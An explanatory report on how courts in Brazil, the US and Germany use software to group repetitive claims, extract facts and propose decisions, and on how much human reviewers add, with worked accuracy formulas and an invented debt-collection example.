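# Human review of AI-proposed court decisions on repetitive claims

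## Repetitive claims and the place of the human reviewer

Repetitive claims are separate lawsuits that raise the same legal question on nearly the same facts. For example, a debt collector may sue thousands of cardholders on the same standard contract, or thousands of passengers may sue an airline over late flights. Each claim has its own parties, file and judgment, whereas in a class action a single judgment resolves all the claims. Courts have long handled repetitive claims with templates and clerks. Some courts now also use machine learning software that groups the claims, extracts facts from the documents and proposes an outcome, a recommendation or a draft decision. The reviewer is the person who accepts, changes or rejects that proposal, and may be a clerk, a lawyer on the court's staff or a judge. How much the reviewer adds depends on what he or she does with the proposal and on how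 often the software's proposals are wrong.

### Who sues, and who never answers

Brazil's courts had 75.5 million cases pending at the end of 2025. They received 40.9 million new cases that year, the most on record, and closed 45.2 million. Estado de Minas' *Judiciário tem 75,5 milhões de processos pendentes* (2026) reports these figures from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises the administration of the country's courts. Most cases are in the state courts, which held 62.2 million of the 80.6 million pending at the end of 2024, according to the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025).

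In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari (a Brazilian federal judge), Narang and Chien (2025) attribute the volume of cases to several causes. Brazil's constitution guarantees access to the courts and free legal help for those who cannot pay, and nearly 30% of cases in 2021 had state-funded assistance. There is one lawyer for every 152 people. Only about 12% of cases settle, so judges have to decide most of the rest, and each judge issues an average of about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Hiring has not kept up with new cases. In *Data Venia*, a column in the newspaper Correio Braziliense, Campos (2026) cites legal yearbook figures showing that new cases rose 61% between 2009 and 2025, while the number of judges rose 18%. New cases per judge therefore rose from roughly 1,850 to 2,530.

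A fairly small set of organisations appears in many of these cases. Large companies or government bodies were parties to 25% of Brazilian cases in 2024, and *Transforming Justice* (Suriani and Pacheco, 2025) treats this as the share of mass litigation. It is a rough proxy, since a bank can also have an unusual lawsuit. The state is a claimant when it enforces taxes and a defendant when people claim benefits. Itabira Online reported that an early version of the CNJ's public list of frequent litigants had the economy ministry, the Federal District and two banks among the top claimants. Airlines are mostly defendants, and passengers and others brought more than 1.3 million air-transport cases in the state courts from 2020 to 2025, according to Estado de Minas' *Brasil registra 40,9 milhões de novos processos* (2026).

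Since 2008 Brazil has built a system of precedent around such claims. When a superior court sees many similar lawsuits, it selects a leading case and suspends the others. Once it has decided the leading case, judges must apply the ruling to the suspended claims and to later ones like them. In June 2026, for instance, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's constitutional court, postponed ruling on whether app drivers are employees of the platforms they drive for, and Campos notes that thousands of lawsuits will follow whatever it decides. Some 16.4 million Brazilian cases were on hold at the end of 2025. Nobody outside the CNJ can tell how many of them were waiting for a leading case, because the published figure also includes cases delayed by fugitive defendants, unpaid government debts and other causes.

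In the United States, the standard example is consumer debt. A lender writes off an unpaid credit card balance as a loss (the "charge-off") and sells the account to a debt buyer, a company that buys old debts and sues to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the country, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a defendant does not respond, the claimant can ask the court to rule in its favor for that reason, which is called a default judgment. The Los Angeles court's staff receive up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases.

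It is harder to establish why the other 94% stay silent. Lack of money must be part of the reason, since roughly three quarters of the 15 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve someone who cannot afford a lawyer. Some defendants may not recognize the claim, because the claimant is a debt buyer they never did business with and the account may be years old. Others may never receive the court papers, which go to a last-known address that may be out of date. Some presumably owe the money and see nothing to contest.

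An airline that loses a case has lawyers who read the judgment and can appeal if it contains a mistake. In a default case, nobody on the other side reads the judgment, so the court reviewer's check is the only one left.

### One claim from filing to judgment

In an invented example, a debt buyer called Alder sues a Ms Ruiz in Los Angeles in June 2025 for $3,180 on a store credit card. Under California law, Alder must produce a contract or statement proving that she agreed to the debt, and a declaration under penalty of perjury from someone who knows the business records. It must also prove the charge-off balance, her last-known address and the chain of title, meaning every company that has owned the debt since the charge-off. It must have sued within four years of her last payment, and it may not ask for more in the default judgment than in the complaint. Alder's complaint dates the last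 payment 9 March 2022, but the attached account statement, many pages further in, dates it 9 March 2021. Someone at Alder typed the wrong year in the complaint, and Alder actually sued three months too late.

Ms Ruiz does not respond, and Alder requests a default judgment. Software places the claim against her in a batch, a group of claims that the system has classified as similar and that the court handles together. The batch contains 400 Alder lawsuits with the same contract form and template declaration. The system then extracts the names, the balance, the owners of the debt, and the date of last payment. It copies the date correctly from the complaint. Based on these facts, it proposes granting Alder $3,180 and marks every requirement as satisfied.

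A research attorney, a lawyer the court employs to check files, now reviews the proposal. In Los Angeles, case files average about 55 pages, and the attorneys spend about four minutes on each. She will reject the proposal if she opens the statement and compares the dates. But the summary contains no contradiction, so if she reads only that, she will find nothing wrong. A judge will then sign, and Alder can seek to garnish Ms Ruiz's wages.

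The chain is a composite. The Los Angeles requirements are real, and Worledge and colleagues have used law students as reviewers to test software that checks them, but handling claims in batches is more typical of Brazil. Suppose a superior court there has ruled on a certain bank fee and the system proposes to apply that ruling to 5,000 suspended claims. The law is then settled, but the reviewer must still check whether each claim really is the same case, a question Ms Ruiz does not face. If a customer signed a different contract, the reviewer can find that out only if someone reads it.

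### Who reviews, and what reviewing means

The person who reads the proposal is often not the person who signs the decision. In Los Angeles, a research attorney and a judge split the work. American federal judges have law clerks who research and draft for them. In a Brazilian court of first instance, the judge runs a *vara*, which is both courtroom and office, and manages its staff and hearings. Panels decide appeals, and about 90% of their decisions come from online sessions in which the judges take part at different times, according to Veja's *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025* (2026). In the highest courts, software examines appeals before any judge does. At the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which keeps the interpretation of federal law uniform, the ATHOS system looks for appeals that may fall under the procedure for repetitive claims before the court assigns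 them to a judge. Officials at the STF use the VICTOR system to check whether appeals meet the constitutional conditions for a hearing.

With so many people involved, the word "review" covers at least three activities, and much of the confusion about AI in courts comes from failing to distinguish them. Signing means putting one's name and authority to the decision. Checking means comparing the proposal with the file, as the research attorney does if she opens Alder's statement. Deciding afresh means reading the file and reaching an outcome without relying on the proposal.

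A judge can sign a draft without checking it. In 2024 a Brazilian judge signed one that a clerk had produced with ChatGPT without telling him. The draft contained false facts and invented precedents, and the defendant was wrongly convicted, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026), a profile of AI in the country's justice system. This was a criminal case, but drafts on repetitive claims also pass from clerk to judge for signature. A regional inspectorate first shelved the matter because it saw no disciplinary offence, and the CNJ then decided to investigate. *Brazil* also describes a case in which inspectors opened an investigation into a judge whose output had reportedly jumped from about 80 decisions a month to 969 in August 2024. Over 22 eight-hour working days, that leaves about eleven minutes per decision if the judge did nothing else. The inspectors found decisions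 without reasoning and citations of precedents that do not exist.

The inspectors objected to the content rather than the time taken. Eleven minutes does not in itself prove neglect. The Los Angeles attorneys have four minutes, and Brazilian judges by one estimate issue 100 to 150 rulings of all kinds a day, most of them procedural, which would leave three to five minutes for each.

When reporters ask American judges about AI, they tend to describe deciding afresh. Three judges told Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that they make up their own minds before letting the software draft, though this is their own account. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, also has an AI tool prepare a chronology of the case before the hearing, but he reads the filings himself. A judge who relied on such a chronology without reading the filings would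 be deciding on facts the software had selected, even if the decision came before the draft. In Ms Ruiz's case, that judge would reason independently but still get the date wrong.

### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a claim can only be granted or refused, and one of these outcomes is correct. Proposal accuracy, *a*, is the share of proposals that are correct. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, *f*, is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer changes.

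A final decision can be right for two reasons. Either the proposal was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of all claims, or the proposal was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*c*. Therefore:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without review, the accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting this from the accuracy with review gives the reviewer's contribution, (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*. Review makes the decisions more accurate only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *af*.

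Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong proposals (*c* = 0.6) and makes 2% of correct ones wrong (*f* = 0.02). These rates are illustrative. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims with this reviewer and two AI systems of different quality.

| | *a* = 0.95 | *a* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals the reviewer corrects | 300 | 60 |
| Correct proposals | 9,500 | 9,900 |
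| Correct proposals the reviewer spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Correct decisions after review | 9,610 (96.1%) | 9,762 (97.6%) |
| Effect of review | +110 | −138 |

The reviewer catches the same share of errors and spoils the same share of correct proposals in both columns. The better system leaves fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct proposals to spoil, so review lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points instead of raising it by 1.1. With this reviewer, the break-even accuracy is *a* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), or about 96.8%. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the correct proposals to be of use.

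A reviewer who only signs has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0 and leaves accuracy unchanged. A reviewer who decides every claim afresh, and whose mistakes are independent of the system's, corrects wrong proposals as often as they decide correctly and spoils correct proposals as often as they err. Deciding afresh therefore helps if the reviewer alone is more accurate than the system. Checking can help even if the reviewer alone is less accurate. The reviewer in the table would improve on a 95% system even if she got only 90% of claims right working alone, because she changes a proposal only when she has found something in the file.

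Courts seldom know *c* or *f*, because measuring either requires someone to establish the right answer independently. They can easily measure the agreement rate, the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that the reviewer accepts, but it is a poor substitute for *c* and *f*. The reviewer in the table accepts 95.1% of proposals when *a* is 0.95. A reviewer who rejected one proposal in twenty at random would accept 95.0%, but the final decisions would be 90.5% accurate instead of 96.1%.

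A low catch rate may occur because the documents don't reveal the error, because the reviewer has no time to look for it, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The most damaging form of automation bias is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong proposal on a case that the reviewer would have decided correctly alone. Detecting over-reliance requires an experiment in which an unaided group decides the same cases, because court records don't show how people would have decided them without the software.

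The formula also counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. If the court wrongly grants Alder's request, Ms Ruiz may lose part of her wages to a claim that the law had already barred, whereas if it wrongly refuses because of a supposedly missing address, Alder can file an amended complaint and try again. In the right-hand column the reviewer corrects 60 decisions and spoils 198, so review still does more good than harm if the average error corrected is more than 3.3 times as serious as the average error introduced. That seems quite possible for default judgments, provided the reviewer's own errors are mostly unnecessary refusals. The formula also treats *c* as fixed while *a* improves, which may overestimate the reviewer, because a person who has seen 99 correct proposals in a row has less reason to open the hundredth file.

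Courts keep human reviewers for accountability as well as accuracy. Brazil's rules leave the judge fully responsible for the decision, whatever tool he or she used. The public seems to want this too. Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which participants accepted AI as a guide for judges but did not want the final decision to rest on it. In the same study, when AI took part in the decision, Black participants rated the legitimacy of judges higher than White and Hispanic participants did. But having a human responsible for the decision would not help Ms Ruiz if that person had not opened the statement.

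### How many courts use it, and what is coming in

Brazil has the most developed public count. Its courts reported 178 AI initiatives in the CNJ's survey for 2024, still the latest as of March 2026, and nearly half of the courts reported some use of generative AI, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Most of the 178 initiatives are systems that classify or predict, and their uses include detecting mass litigation. However, an initiative is not necessarily a working tool. Suriani and Pacheco followed the projects in the CNJ's data from 2021 to 2023 and found that their number rose by 238%, but that courts had abandoned more than 65% of them by 2023.

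The best figures for the United States concern federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey led from Northwestern University, which drew a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, ahead of document review at 15.5%. Because the response rate was 22.3%, judges who care about AI, whether for or against it, may be over-represented. The survey also leaves out state courts, which handle most debt claims and for which there is less evidence. The Los Angeles court began a one-year pilot of an AI tool for judges in March 2026, limited to certain civil motions.

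Changes in court filings suggest that litigants are using AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of federal civil cases from people without a lawyer stood at about 11% for two decades and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same share, 16.94%, for the period after ChatGPT's release. Shah and Levy also found that the paperwork grew faster than the number of cases. By mid-2025, the volume of docket entries in the first 180 days of such cases was 158% above its average before generative AI. In their samples, a detector flagged AI-written text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Neither paper claims to have shown that AI caused the rise in cases without a lawyer, but both find it hard to see as a continuation of the old trend.

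Total federal civil filings rose by only 2.9% between the two periods, according to Cohen-Sasson's figures, because cases with lawyers fell slightly while cases without them rose by more than half. Judges' impressions also differ. A state judge in Washington told Law360 that litigants who once filed one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes", while the chief federal judge in the District of Columbia has noticed no great increase on his own docket, although such filings have doubled in his court since 2019. For repetitive claims in particular, the evidence is mixed. Shah and Levy see growth in consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, where much of the work is producing a standard document. In Social Security cases, the federal cases most similar to Brazilian benefit claims, Cohen-Sasson finds that the share of people without lawyers fell.

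In debt collection, by contrast, the claimant is a company and the person without a lawyer is usually the defendant. Worledge and colleagues expect debt buyers to use AI to sue more people and cite Shah and Levy in support, but Shah and Levy counted self-represented litigants in federal court. The expectation is still reasonable, because debt buyers already work from templates and have an incentive to make them cheaper. Debt cases in Los Angeles were already increasing. If the requests there doubled and the number of research attorneys stayed the same, the time for Ms Ruiz's file would fall from four minutes to two.

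## Grouping similar claims

Software that groups similar claims can let a court keep up when its caseload doubles and its staff stays the same, because staff don't have to start from nothing with every file. A clerk works out once what a debt claim on Alder's contract form requires and applies the answer to the whole batch. This is safe only if the claims are alike in the ways that matter legally, but the software mostly compares their wording.

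### From a page to a vector

Most appeals reach the STF as scanned pages, often with stamps, stains and handwritten notes. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the images into text. A second program then converts the text to lower case, reduces words to their stems and removes very common words such as "the" and "of". In *VICTOR*, a study of 45,532 appeals to the STF, Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020) also combined each reference to a statute into a single word, so that "Law 11,419" would not be split into "law" and a number.

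The system converts the cleaned text into a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the list has one number for each word in the vocabulary, which is how often that word occurs in the document. Most systems also weight the counts. The usual method, tf-idf, multiplies each count by the logarithm of *N*/*d*, where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *d* is the number that contain the word. This weight is zero for a word that appears in every document and increases as the word gets rarer.

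A system that compares claims by word counts treats "debt" and "balance due" as unrelated. The STJ's Athos system reduces this problem by using a method called Paragraph Vector. During training, a neural network adjusts a set of numbers for each document until they help to predict the document's words, so documents that use words in similar contexts get similar numbers. *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the STJ trained the model on 328,000 documents and describes each new one with 300 numbers. Reviewers can't read these numbers to see why two claims were grouped, whereas with word counts they can at least list the words the claims share.

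Preprocessing removes some information before any comparison starts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues got their best results on legal themes by keeping only words found in at least 10% of documents, so the vector omits a fact that comes up in only one file in fifty. Athos removes prepositions, articles and adverbs. *Não*, the Portuguese "not", is an adverb, so such a filter would delete it unless someone had made an exception.

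### Two claims that differ by one word

The standard score for comparing two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so a long document does not score higher just because it is long. With word counts, the score runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions.

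Suppose Alder files three more complaints in June 2025, again under the four-year limit. Each has one sentence about the last payment.

| Claim | Sentence | Words left after cleaning | Filed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defendant made her last payment on the account in March 2021. | defendant, made, last, payment, account, March, 2021 | No |
| 2 | The defendant made his last payment on the account in March 2022. | defendant, made, last, payment, account, March, 2022 | Yes |
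| 3 | The cardholder sent no money after March 2021. | cardholder, sent, money, March, 2021 | No |

Claims 1 and 2 have seven words each and share six, so their similarity is 6/(√7 × √7) = 0.86. Claims 1 and 3 share only "March" and "2021", which gives 2/(√7 × √5) = 0.34. Yet the court should refuse claims 1 and 3 for the same reason and may grant claim 2. The score puts the wrong pair together. (Cleaning has also removed the "no" from claim 3, which now seems to concern money that the cardholder did send.)

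In a full complaint, the decisive word affects the similarity even less. If claims 1 and 2 each contain 300 different words, once each, and differ only in the year, their similarity is 299/300, or 0.997. Giving rarer words more weight helps a little. If each shared word appears in half of the court's complaints and each of the two years in a tenth of them, the year has about 3.3 times the weight of any other word, and the similarity drops to 0.964.

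The claim against Ms Ruiz is even harder to group correctly. The complaint matches those that Alder filed in time because its year is mistyped, and software that compares only complaints does not use the account statement.

### Thresholds and clusters

The court can turn similarity scores into batches by setting a threshold and putting two claims together if their score is above it. A low threshold gives large batches that contain more dissimilar claims, while a high one gives small batches and leaves many claims ungrouped.

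No similarity threshold can reliably separate claims with different years, because harmless differences in names, addresses and balances also change the score. If these details take up ten of a complaint's 300 words, then by simple word counts two Alder claims with the same year score 0.967, and two with different years score 0.963. The threshold would have to fall between those scores, and one long street name is enough to erase the difference. A court can instead sort on the decisive fact itself, as German judges do with the OLGA system in diesel-car cases, but the software must then extract that fact correctly.

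A clustering algorithm uses the scores to form the groups. Some algorithms, such as k-means, require a person to choose the number of groups in advance. Others start with each claim in its own group and keep merging the closest groups until no two are close enough to merge. Athos forms its groups without a preset number, which suits a court that does not know how many kinds of dispute it has received.

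Merging can also produce chains. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Claims A and C are 30 degrees apart, and claim B lies midway between them. A and B score 0.97, as do B and C, so both pairs pass. A and C score only 0.87, but an algorithm that merges groups whenever any two members are close enough will put all three in one batch. A reviewer who reads only A and B will have no reason to suspect that C is less similar to A.

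### Known themes: VICTOR at the STF

Clustering software groups claims without anyone first labelling them by legal question. Classification requires experts to label past cases so that the software can learn which words go with which label. VICTOR is a classifier, and its labels are "general repercussion" themes, which are numbered legal questions that the STF has recognised as important beyond the individual case. The STF's answers to these questions bind the lower courts.

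VICTOR converts the images to text, splits the file into separate documents, picks out the five most important types (such as the appeal and the judgment under appeal) and then checks for the 27 most frequent themes. According to Salomão and colleagues, the whole sequence takes about five seconds. VICTOR only suggests a theme and does not draft anything, and the STF's staff and justices still have to validate the suggestion.

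Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe the method in a research version. They trained a separate classifier for each theme, which gives every appeal a score from 0 to 1, and assigned the theme if the score reached 0.5. An appeal can therefore have more than one theme. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of appeals given a theme that really belong to it) and recall (the share of appeals belonging to a theme that the classifier finds):

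F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale of 0 to 100, the best model tested scored 89.6 when common themes counted for more and 88.4 when all themes counted equally. Always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 37.5 and 2.4 on the same measures. The model's scores varied widely by theme, however, and it scored only 69 on Theme 232. If precision and recall were equal for that theme, nearly a third of the appeals the model assigned to it did not belong there, and the model missed nearly a third of the appeals that did.

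The STF's own published figure, an accuracy of 94.13%, is higher but refers to recognising types of document. *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts* (Depieri and Meier) traces it to the court's 2018 management report. A high score is easy to get on that task. In the research data, a program that labelled every page "other" would have had a weighted F1 of 87. The best page-by-page model reached 94.6 on the weighted measure but only 71 when all types counted equally. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reported accuracy of 95% in its account of how VICTOR suggests themes. This may be the same figure rounded up, and it is not good evidence of accuracy on themes.

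Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained two models to predict an appeal's theme, one with the "other" pages, such as certificates, and one without them. Including these pages raised the weighted F1 from 84.6 to 90.3, although the court's experts had expected them to contain little information about the theme. A suggestion may therefore rest partly on pages that a lawyer would not consult to decide what the appeal is about, and a reviewer who reads only the main documents will not always see why the software chose the theme.

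If an appeal is assigned the wrong theme, the lower court receives it with a precedent that does not answer the appeal. Depieri and Meier cite an STF director's estimate that the STF returned about 36,000 appeals to lower courts in 2019, half of them because of general repercussion issues.

VICTOR saves less work than the STF claims. Belli and colleagues repeat the STF's figure of about 22,000 hours saved per semester, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues give 22,000 hours as the time people needed to sort all the roughly 42,000 cases that arrived in a semester, about 31 minutes each. VICTOR could save that much only if people stopped sorting altogether, and they have not. Salomão and colleagues found no substantial measurable gain in productivity, because staff check VICTOR's suggestions in the same way that they analyse appeals without it.

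A classifier also becomes outdated, and Salomão and colleagues list constant retraining for new themes among the main difficulties. The STF trained the installed version on 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, and Depieri and Meier found no public information on how the court has updated it. Themes can be hard to tell apart, too. *GLARE* (2024), a study of matching appeals to the STJ's repetitive themes, describes two themes that refer to the same statute and article and to the limitation period. It therefore treats the task as a search problem, in which the software retrieves the relevant themes for each appeal.

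### Groups without labels: Athos, VitorIA and Collectivus

Because Athos learns without labels, it can find disputes for which no theme exists yet. It can also take a model case and search for similar ones, pending or decided. Court staff then supply the legal distinctions that the vectors don't capture. Under the STJ's manual (2024) for the team that looks for new repetitive questions, staff first check whether the court has already settled the question. They then choose model cases, let Athos build a group around them, and read the appeals that arrive in it.

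The manual shows why the choice of model case matters. It treats moral damages for a health insurer's breach of contract and moral damages for a breach in a property sale as completely different questions. They need separate groups with their own model cases, even though the sentences about moral damages may be almost identical in both.

The STJ reports that six people now do the screening for repetitive questions that used to take 32, and do it better. Salomão and colleagues note that the unit that develops Athos finds its effects hard to measure, because it would have to audit other departments. The fall in staff is therefore a fact about how the court is organised, but the claim of better quality rests on the court's own judgment. With VICTOR, staff recheck everything and nobody can find a saving. At the STJ, the number of staff fell by four fifths, so people must be doing less of something.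 The figures don't show whether they dropped useless work or useful checks, which is what matters for the parties.

The STF added its own clustering system, VitorIA, in 2023. Depieri and Meier report that it helped identify four new general repercussion themes that year and 19 in 2024, on matters such as teachers' pay and taxes. People then had to decide whether each group raised a question worth a binding answer. This use of clustering is fairly safe because a case that doesn't belong in the group does little harm while the justices are still choosing the question, though it can do harm later, when the answer is applied to everyone in the group.

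In Rondônia, a state in the Amazon, the court's Collectivus tool compares the texts of lawsuits, groups those that are identical or very similar, and alerts judges in the software they already use. It also suggests links to existing or possible precedents, but only a judge can make them. OECD's *NugepIA* (2026), an entry on the precedent system that includes Collectivus, reports full implementation in December 2025 and 95.8% precision in comparing complex legal documents. The entry does not say how many documents the court tested or who decided which were similar. If the figure held for individual claims, a batch of 200 would contain about eight that did not belong. Precision also doesn't account for similar claims that the tool missed.

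### The MIDAS pilot in Ceará

The most detailed measurement of how grouping affects people's work comes from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará in the northeast. The state court's MIDAS system groups rulings that judges have already made, so it does not propose outcomes. After a ruling, a clerk in a central office prepares the document that carries it out, such as a summons, an attachment order or a notice to the parties. If ten orders all call for a summons in a debt case, MIDAS groups them so that the clerk can work out the required steps once, then fill in the names, addresses and amounts on ten letters.

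Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *AI and Judicial Productivity*, compared 62 clerks who produced 43,614 documents from 30 June to 14 August 2025. Of these clerks, 37 had access to MIDAS and 25 worked in the usual way, one ruling at a time. The clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day, which is 37% above the other group's average. They passed 100 documents in a day 24 times, against twice in the other group. When the researchers excluded every clerk who had ever passed 100, the gain was still about 8 documents a day.

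The researchers randomised the rulings but not the clerks, using a script that shuffled each cluster and set aside a share for ordinary handling. The randomisation was only partly successful because urgent rulings could not wait for MIDAS to collect enough similar ones. Urgent work made up 44% of the documents in the ordinary group and 2% in the MIDAS group. The estimate hardly changed when Pierri and colleagues adjusted for urgency and type of ruling. This suggests that differences in workload did not distort it much, but one group of clerks may still have been faster to begin with. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error of 4.7 is consistent with anything from almost no gain to about 19 extra documents a day. The measured gain is probably too small, however, because 22 of the 37 clerks with MIDAS used it for only part of their work. One author is a clerk at the court, and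 the Inter-American Development Bank, which published the study, helps finance the programme behind MIDAS.

The paper expresses the gain as a fall from 16 minutes per document to 12, assuming 30 documents a day without MIDAS. But if 10 more documents a day is a 37% increase, the base is nearer 26, and the time per document falls from about 18 minutes to 13, a similar saving.

Clerks worked faster with MIDAS, but cases did not move faster. Among rulings of normal priority, the median time until the clerk produced the document was six days with MIDAS and two days without it. Pierri and colleagues link the longer times mainly to the shortage of urgent work in the MIDAS group, but this comparison excludes urgent work. Waiting for a batch to fill and the different mix of rulings may each explain some of the difference. A court that adopts batching to reduce delay should measure delay as well as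 output per clerk.

The pilot did not measure quality. Pierri and colleagues argue that a bad grouping reduces efficiency but does not affect the parties' rights, since the judge has already ruled and the clerk stays in control. That is true of the ruling, but a defendant's time to respond starts with the summons, and a clerk who analyses one order and produces ten letters may not have checked the other nine orders. If one of the ten needed a different notice, a person like Ms Ruiz could face a deadline she never heard about. The court now plans a statewide randomised trial, which will also cover a tool that helps judges draft decisions. With that tool, a grouping error could directly affect the outcome.

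### Reviewing a batch

Grouping changes the question a reviewer has to answer. Belli and colleagues observe that staff who once asked which legal issue, if any, an appeal depends on now ask whether each appeal in a group depends on issue X. They consider the second question much simpler and well suited to a human. It is simpler, but it is also easier to answer too soon, because a reviewer who finds issue X early in a file may stop reading and miss a later fact that takes the claim outside the precedent.

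With a large batch the reviewer may not open every file at all. In Minas Gerais, for example, judges have approved a whole batch in one act. Suppose a batch contains 200 claims and six of them don't belong. The reviewer picks some files at random and recognises every misplaced claim that she reads. If she reads *n* files, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − C(194, *n*) / C(200, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* files from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *n* files come from the 194 correct ones.

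| Files read | Chance of finding at least one | Misplaced claims found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 0.3 of 6 |
| 50 | 83% | 1.5 of 6 |
| 78 | 95% | 2.3 of 6 |
| 200 | 100% | 6 of 6 |

What a reviewer does after finding a misplaced claim matters as much as how many files she reads. If she removes the misplaced claims she has seen and approves the rest, her catch rate for grouping errors equals the share of files she reads, which is 5% for ten files and 25% for fifty. If she instead reads the whole batch whenever she finds a misplaced claim, the catch rate rises to 27% and 83%. The second rule takes much more reading, an average of 61 files in a batch like this one if she starts with ten. But she does the extra reading only in batches that contain misplaced claims, and stops after ten files in a batch with none.

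Finding no errors in a sample of ten claims proves little. Even if 50 of 200 claims were misplaced, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Reading the claims that the software rates least typical of the batch can catch a misplaced claim that looks different, such as a car-loan dispute among credit-card claims. It would not catch the difference between claims 1 and 2 above, which scored 0.997 and would sit side by side in the middle of the group. For claims like these, reading at random is no worse, and checking one decisive field in all 200 files is better than either.

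These figures also assume that the reviewer always recognises a misplaced claim when she reads it. If she recognises only half, she will find three of the six on average, even if she reads all 200 files.

### When a party objects to the group

The parties know their own contracts and dates, so they could catch grouping errors that a sample misses. Brazilian law lets them object when a court suspends their claim to wait for a leading case. Article 1,037 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to notify the parties of the suspension. Either party can then file a motion to distinguish, which asks the court to let the claim proceed because it raises a different question from the leading case. The other side has five days to respond. If the judge agrees, the claim resumes. Whichever side loses the motion can appeal the decision.

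Suppose one of the 5,000 claims suspended under the bank-fee precedent belongs to a customer who signed a different contract. She would attach it and show that her fee rests on a clause that the superior court is not considering. She does not need to know whether a clerk or a program put her in the group, because the motion challenges the result. This is a strength because, according to Depieri and Meier, lawyers at the STF have no information on whether AI has assessed a case.

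It is unclear how often parties use the motion against a grouping made by software. Depieri and Meier found no public count of the lawsuits the STF has decided with VICTOR's help, so the rate for that system could not be calculated even if the number of motions were known. The OECD reports the precision of Collectivus but not the number of objections.

Few parties are likely to file a motion arguing that their claim differs from the leading case. A customer has to understand the leading case well enough to explain why hers is different, which is hard without a lawyer and may cost more than the disputed fee. A bank that expects to lose may be content to wait. A defendant who never answered the claim will not file a motion about its classification. Repeat litigants such as banks are better placed to do so, because they can compare thousands of suspended claims and pick out the ones where a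 distinction would help them.

A successful motion also corrects only one claim. If six claims were misplaced in the batch of 200 and one customer objects, the other five stay there unless her motion leads the judge to review the rest of the files.

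## Extracting facts and summarising filings

Claims in a batch raise the same question, but each has its own price, dates or mileage, and the outcome may depend on them. Software can get these facts from the documents by extraction or summarising. Extraction finds a named value and copies it into a field, such as "date of last payment: 9 March 2022". Summarising produces a shorter account of a document in prose. A reviewer can check an extracted value or a sentence in a summary by opening the page it came from. But to find out what a summary left out, she has to read the whole document, so the summary saves her no reading.

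### The diesel appeals in Stuttgart

OLGA (Oberlandesgerichts-Assistent) is an extraction system at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, the appeal court for a region where several carmakers are based. Buyers of diesel cars sued Volkswagen, Mercedes, Porsche and other manufacturers over software that allegedly cut nitrogen oxide emissions during official tests but not on the road. Germany has no class action, and nearly every lower-court judgment went to appeal. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) reports more than 13,000 pending diesel appeals in 2023, with hundreds more arriving every month.

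The court assigned four panels of judges to these appeals. Each panel had received over 3,000, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), a written answer from the state's justice ministry to its parliament. The judges had already drafted standard orders for different categories of case. But sorting the appeals into those categories by hand took a great deal of time, according to slides by IBM (2024), the company that built OLGA. An appeal document could run to more than 180 pages. The law firms used templates, but the engine type or emissions standard did not always appear in the same place, so judges had to find it and copy it out.

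The judges of the four panels listed the relevant values for OLGA to look for, such as the vehicle type, the engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer had recalled the car. They also defined the groups of cases, based on their own earlier rulings. For each appeal, OLGA analyses the judgment under appeal, the grounds of appeal and the response. It identifies the sections of these documents as well as the values in them, because a value's reliability depends on where it appears. For example, a mileage in the part of the judgment that records undisputed facts is more reliable than one that only a party's lawyer has asserted.

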